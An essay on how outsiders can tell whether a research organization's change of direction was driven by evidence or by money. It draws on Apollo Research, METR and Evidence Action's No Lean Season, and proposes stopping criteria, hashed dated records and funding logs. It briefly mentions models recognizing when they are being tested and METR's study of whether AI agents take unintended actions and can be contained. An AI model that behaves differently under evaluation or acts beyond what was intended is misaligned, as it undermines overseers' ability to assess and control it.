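The evidence-driven reading is that Apollo concentrated on the work that was producing results. By the end of 2024, its evaluations had revealed behaviour that governments and AI companies could act on, while its new interpretability method worked only on toy networks. A small organization could sensibly have chosen evaluations even if it had plenty of money. When models began to recognize tests, Apollo argued for deeper access months before it made embedded work its main approach. Interpretability was also attracting money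 in 2025, when Goodfire raised $50 million, so if Apollo had only wanted to follow investors, it could have become a company earlier and kept Sharkey's team.

One interpretation is that funding drove Apollo's choices, and it kept the work that somebody would pay for. In December 2024 it wanted to expand its interpretability research and was seeking a large funder. By the following June, the head of that research and two of his colleagues worked for a much richer company, though the method was improving and nobody had published a result against it. Apollo continued with evaluations, which already brought in contracts from governments and AI companies. It then took money from investors, built a product, and moved towards evaluations that depend on AI companies' cooperation.

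The outcome of Apollo's search for a large interpretability funder would best separate these readings of the 2025 decision. If a funder offered enough to support Sharkey's team for several years and Apollo still chose evaluations, a shortage of money can't explain the choice. If every funder refused, and Apollo would have kept the team with their support, the shortage was at least a necessary cause. The funders' reasons for refusing would also matter, since they may have doubted that the method would ever work on large models. Apollo and the funders it approached presumably know what happened, but none of them seems to have disclosed it publicly.

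## What can be fixed in advance so that the reason for a pivot can be checked later?

Apollo Research could have kept a dated list of the funders it approached and their answers, then published it a year or two later so that outsiders could check why it chose evaluations over interpretability. It is too late to start such a list after a pivot, because the people writing it already know which reasons they need it to support.

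Commitments made earlier don't have this problem. In January, Larkfield's director doesn't know what the March experiments will show or that a government agency will call in May, so the director can't tailor anything written in January to either event.

### Written stopping criteria

A stopping criterion is a result, written down before the work starts, that would lead an organization to end or shrink a research direction. Larkfield might write that most of its interpretability staff will move to other work if its method explains less than 30 per cent of a particular model's behaviour by December. Readers then know, before anyone has seen the result, what would lead the laboratory to continue.

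A criterion set in advance is less useful if organizations that pivot for money would often miss it too. Suppose that 80 per cent of laboratories that leave a subject because of evidence have missed their own target, compared with 20 per cent of those that leave for money. A missed target is then four times as likely when the reason is evidence. If the target is so ambitious that the shares are 95 and 90 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and a missed target is almost worthless as evidence of the reason. A director who wants to be free to leave can therefore make the criterion useless by setting a target that nobody could reach.

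An organization can also game the process by setting several targets and mentioning only the one it missed. If Larkfield sets five independent targets and has a 20 per cent chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The director should publish all the targets together and name an outsider to measure the results.

A public stopping criterion also helps expose organizations that stay with a subject only because the money stays, since a laboratory that misses its target and carries on can be asked to explain why. But a funder may read the criterion as a lack of confidence, and good researchers may not want a job with a possible end date.

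### No Lean Season

No AI safety organization seems to have published a numerical stopping criterion for a research direction and then acted on it. A better-documented case of testing a programme and then ending it comes from development aid. Evidence Action, a nonprofit that expands promising anti-poverty programmes, ran No Lean Season, which offered poor farm workers in Bangladesh interest-free loans to travel for work in the hungry season before the harvest. According to Apolitical's *Scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints*, Evidence Action wanted to know whether more people migrated, and whether household income or consumption rose as a result.

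Karen Levy of Evidence Action described its stopping rule to a radio reporter: if a programme had no impact, "then we'll shut it down" (WJCT, 2019). The broadcast came after the disappointing results, so it doesn't show that Evidence Action had stated the rule beforehand. But the organization had committed to a large test before it knew the result.

GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* describes the test. Smaller randomized trials in 2008 and 2014 had found that the programme increased migration, income and consumption, but a 2013 trial had failed, perhaps because of political violence. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimated that the programme was about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and made it a top charity in November 2017. That season, Evidence Action offered loans to 158,155 households, almost ten times as many as the year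 before, while researchers ran a new randomized trial.

The trial found no evidence that the larger programme affected migration, and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption. The researchers thought this was most likely because field staff, who had targets for the number of loans, had concentrated on people who would have migrated anyway. Severe flooding might also have been the cause, or the programme might not work at that scale.

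GiveWell cut its forecast for the programme from 80 to 40 per cent of the extra migration seen in the most successful part of the earlier trials. This halved its estimate of cost-effectiveness, and it removed the programme from its top charities. Evidence Action agreed and stopped seeking donations for the programme, but didn't shut it down. It still had more than two years of funding, so it changed the design and started another large trial in 2018. This was a sensible response to one bad result with a possible fix, but an outsider could not have predicted it from Levy's rule, which set no number of failed trials and no deadline.

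Evidence Action then closed the programme before the second trial's results were in. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* explains that in February 2019 Evidence Action's leaders heard allegations about improperly obtained government licences and a request for a bribe. They ended the contract with the local partner that ran the programme. The law firm they hired learned little more about the licences because the partner largely didn't cooperate. The firm also found that some of Evidence Action's staff had made contradictory statements, including about a payment of roughly $400 that broke the organization's rules. An anonymous commenter on GiveWell's post denied parts of the post's account.

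In January, a truck hit a shed at a brick kiln and killed 13 people, five of them from households the programme had supported. GiveWell thought that neither the accident nor the staff's conduct had contributed to the closure. Another funder, the Global Innovation Fund, suspended its funding for the programme after learning of the deaths and the alleged financial impropriety.

Evidence Action's *The greatest hits of 2019* gives the disappointing 2017 results and the loss of the partner as its reasons for ending the programme. The organization said at the time that rebuilding the programme would cost too much compared with its other opportunities, and stressed that it wasn't claiming migration subsidies don't work. This explanation is narrower than "the programme failed" and fits the record better.

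The bad trial alone had led to a redesign, and the programme had not run out of money. According to GiveWell, losing the partner was the deciding factor. The closure therefore seems to have resulted from the trial and the management problem together, and neither "evidence-driven" nor "funding-driven" describes it well.

Evidence and funding also changed together throughout. The 2017 trial made Evidence Action less hopeful and led to the programme losing the recommendation that brought in donations. The allegations contributed to the loss of the partner and the suspension of another funder's money. Testing in advance gave everyone a dated result, but it couldn't separate the influence of evidence from that of money, because the main funder had also promised to follow the evidence.

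The plan for the leftover money is more informative. Donors had earmarked it for No Lean Season, and GiveWell wanted to move its share to Evidence Action's deworming programme. A large part came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell planned to recommend that Good Ventures reduce its next deworming grant by the same amount, so Evidence Action had little to gain financially from the closure.

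Evidence Action also halted a literacy and numeracy programme called Winning Start that year, and its *Exited programs* gives a lack of resources as the reason. An organization that admits it halted one programme for lack of resources is somewhat more believable when it gives a different reason for ending another.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Writing down a test in advance may also change the decision itself. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial with 116 Italian start-ups. Two groups of founders had ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught one group to predict how its idea would perform and to test its hypotheses rigorously. In data collected 16 times over about a year, that group was more likely to pivot to a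 different idea, but no more likely to drop out in the early stages.

Larger samples gave different results. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision‐making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reported on four trials with 759 firms. The training made founders more likely to abandon their ideas. Trained founders also tended to make a few radical changes rather than none or many, so the training did not simply increase pivots. That may be why the Innovation Growth Lab reports that the training reduced the number of pivots in one trial, which was run within a three-month course for new founders.

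These results suggest that people who state and test their hypotheses make different decisions, but no one in the trials had to follow a published criterion. The trials also didn't test whether an outsider could later work out why a founder had pivoted.

Founders can also test their predictions on customers. A founder who predicts that restaurants will pay for a booking tool can ask 20 restaurants this month, and has no control over their answers. Larkfield has no outside customers for its explanations of neural networks, so its researchers must invent their own measure of progress, which may be a bad one. If Google DeepMind's interpretability team had based a stopping criterion on its old score for sparse autoencoders, it might have passed every year without learning whether the method was useful.

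### Slow research

Fixed criteria may end slow research that would eventually have worked. An end-of-2025 deadline for results on a language model would have ended Lee Sharkey's work on network parameters months before his former colleagues reported using a successor method on language models in 2026.

More careful predictions don't remove this risk. VoxEU gives a numerical example in which any idea costs 1.15 to pursue. A founder who predicts precisely pursues only ideas with expected net revenues of 1.8 and rejects middling ones worth 1.0, while a less precise founder pursues both. Which founder does better depends on whose predictions are more accurate, and in young research fields nobody's predictions may be very accurate.

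Camuffo and his co-authors reply in Innovation Growth Lab's *“Confused” or “unimaginative”?* that their method helps founders avoid both mistakes, pursuing bad ideas and rejecting good ones. Results from 382 founders in two of the trials give this some support, since the higher rate of abandonment went with more accurate judgements of a project's value, but those founders could learn from the market.

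In research, a criterion need not end the work at the first miss. Suppose that a promising direction has a 30 per cent chance of missing its target in any year, an unpromising one has an 80 per cent chance, and the years are independent. If one miss ends the work, only 17 per cent of promising directions last five years. If the work ends only after two misses in a row, 73 per cent of promising directions last that long, as do 6 per cent of unpromising ones. Evidence Action did something similar when it responded to one failed trial with a redesign and another trial.

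The deadline can also come from the researchers' own forecast. Sharkey's longest forecast in mid-2025 was three years, and a deadline that long would have left enough time for the 2026 result.

Finally, a missed target can trigger a published review instead of closure. Larkfield would then have to say what it had expected, what happened and why it was continuing. This is weaker than a promise to stop, and a laboratory that depends on a restricted grant will always find a reason to continue. But the review gives outsiders a dated account to compare with later ones, so it is probably the best compromise for slow research.

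### Dated records and funding talks

An organization can also record its decisions as it makes them. On the day Larkfield's director decides to move to testing, the director could write down the evidence, the alternatives, any offers of money and the names of those who disagreed.

The record can stay secret for a while. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string. If Larkfield publishes the string in June and the document two years later, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text hasn't changed since June. MIRI could have done this with its expectations for its secret research programme without revealing any of the research.

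A dated record shows when it was written, but not whether it is true. The director could also write three versions, publish a string for each, and later reveal only the most flattering one. To prevent this, Larkfield could number its records and promise to release all of them, or give them to a trustee. Staff may also be less frank in a document they expect strangers to read.

Disclosing funding talks is harder because it affects other people. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) assigns information about funding, among other subjects, to one of six confidentiality levels. It also warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. Likewise, if Larkfield always denied being in funding talks when it wasn't, a refusal to comment would reveal that it was.

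A log released after a delay avoids most of this. Larkfield could record when each conversation began, who started it and which subjects the funder asked about, and publish the log a year after the talks end. Some donors might give to other organizations to protect their privacy. A funder could also get around the log by mentioning its interest in testing informally, such as at a conference dinner. Funders should keep their own logs so that outsiders can compare the two.

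### Grants that leave room to stop

Unrestricted grants reduce the financial reason for a pivot instead of documenting it. If Larkfield has three years of unrestricted money and moves to testing without any new contract, its available money stayed the same, which nearly answers one of the two counterfactual questions. Larkfield could still be trying to please its funder before renewal, so the grant is most useful when renewal is far off. The funder also gives up control and may pay for stalled work.

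A closing grant would pay researchers to write a final report after a research direction ends. Three researchers paid $200,000 a year each would cost $150,000 for three months. The grant would help most where the people who knew the old work have moved on and nobody has published an assessment of it, as with Apollo's interpretability research. Evidence Action similarly planned to finish collecting and analysing the data from its second trial after closing the programme.

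The funder should promise money for the report when it makes the original grant, because a laboratory in trouble will have other uses for that money. The payment should not depend on what the report concludes. Even so, authors who hope for another grant may be quicker to blame bad luck than an idea the funder favours.

### What METR refuses

An organization can also rule out a financial explanation for a later pivot by refusing certain payments in advance. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at those employees' direction. METR's *Featured Research* says the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

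This policy makes a change in METR's research easier to judge. METR has historically measured what AI agents can do. More recently, it has studied whether they might take actions nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. If METR has kept to the policy, AI companies didn't pay it to take up the new subject.

AI companies do supply METR with other things, including what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that companies normally charge for. METR uses these in its evaluations, research and engineering, and some projects might be too expensive if it had to pay for them all. AI companies also control access to their unreleased models and internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given the researchers laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right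 to block METR's assessments but can request the removal of narrow categories of information, and METR may publicly discuss those removals. These terms protect what METR publishes, but METR can't study a company from the inside without the company's permission, so access could still influence its choice of questions.

In CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that even an unpaid evaluator must ask what will happen after an unfavourable report. METR discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove, which helps. It could also publish the yearly value of its free tokens, so that outsiders could see whether a new research direction came with a large increase.

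Refusing company money makes METR depend more on donors. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. The money comes from many sources, including foundations, a British government institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so no single donor obviously controls its agenda. METR's *Why donate?* says gifts through its recommended donation platform reach it unrestricted. But the rule on individuals covers employees of AI companies without mentioning investors in those companies or former employees who kept their shares.

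The policy also limits how much money METR can raise. METR competes with AI companies for staff, and in *Quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes said that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree. At that time, METR would accept donations from AI company employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened the rule, so an outsider judging an older change of direction should use the rule that applied at the time, which requires dated copies of the policy.

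Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for market-rate payment from the organizations it works for. It refuses payment that depends on the results, as well as separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. These rules protect individual evaluations better than the choice of research direction. A company can't pay Apollo for a favourable result, but it can order more of one kind of test, and Apollo can hire more people to carry it out.
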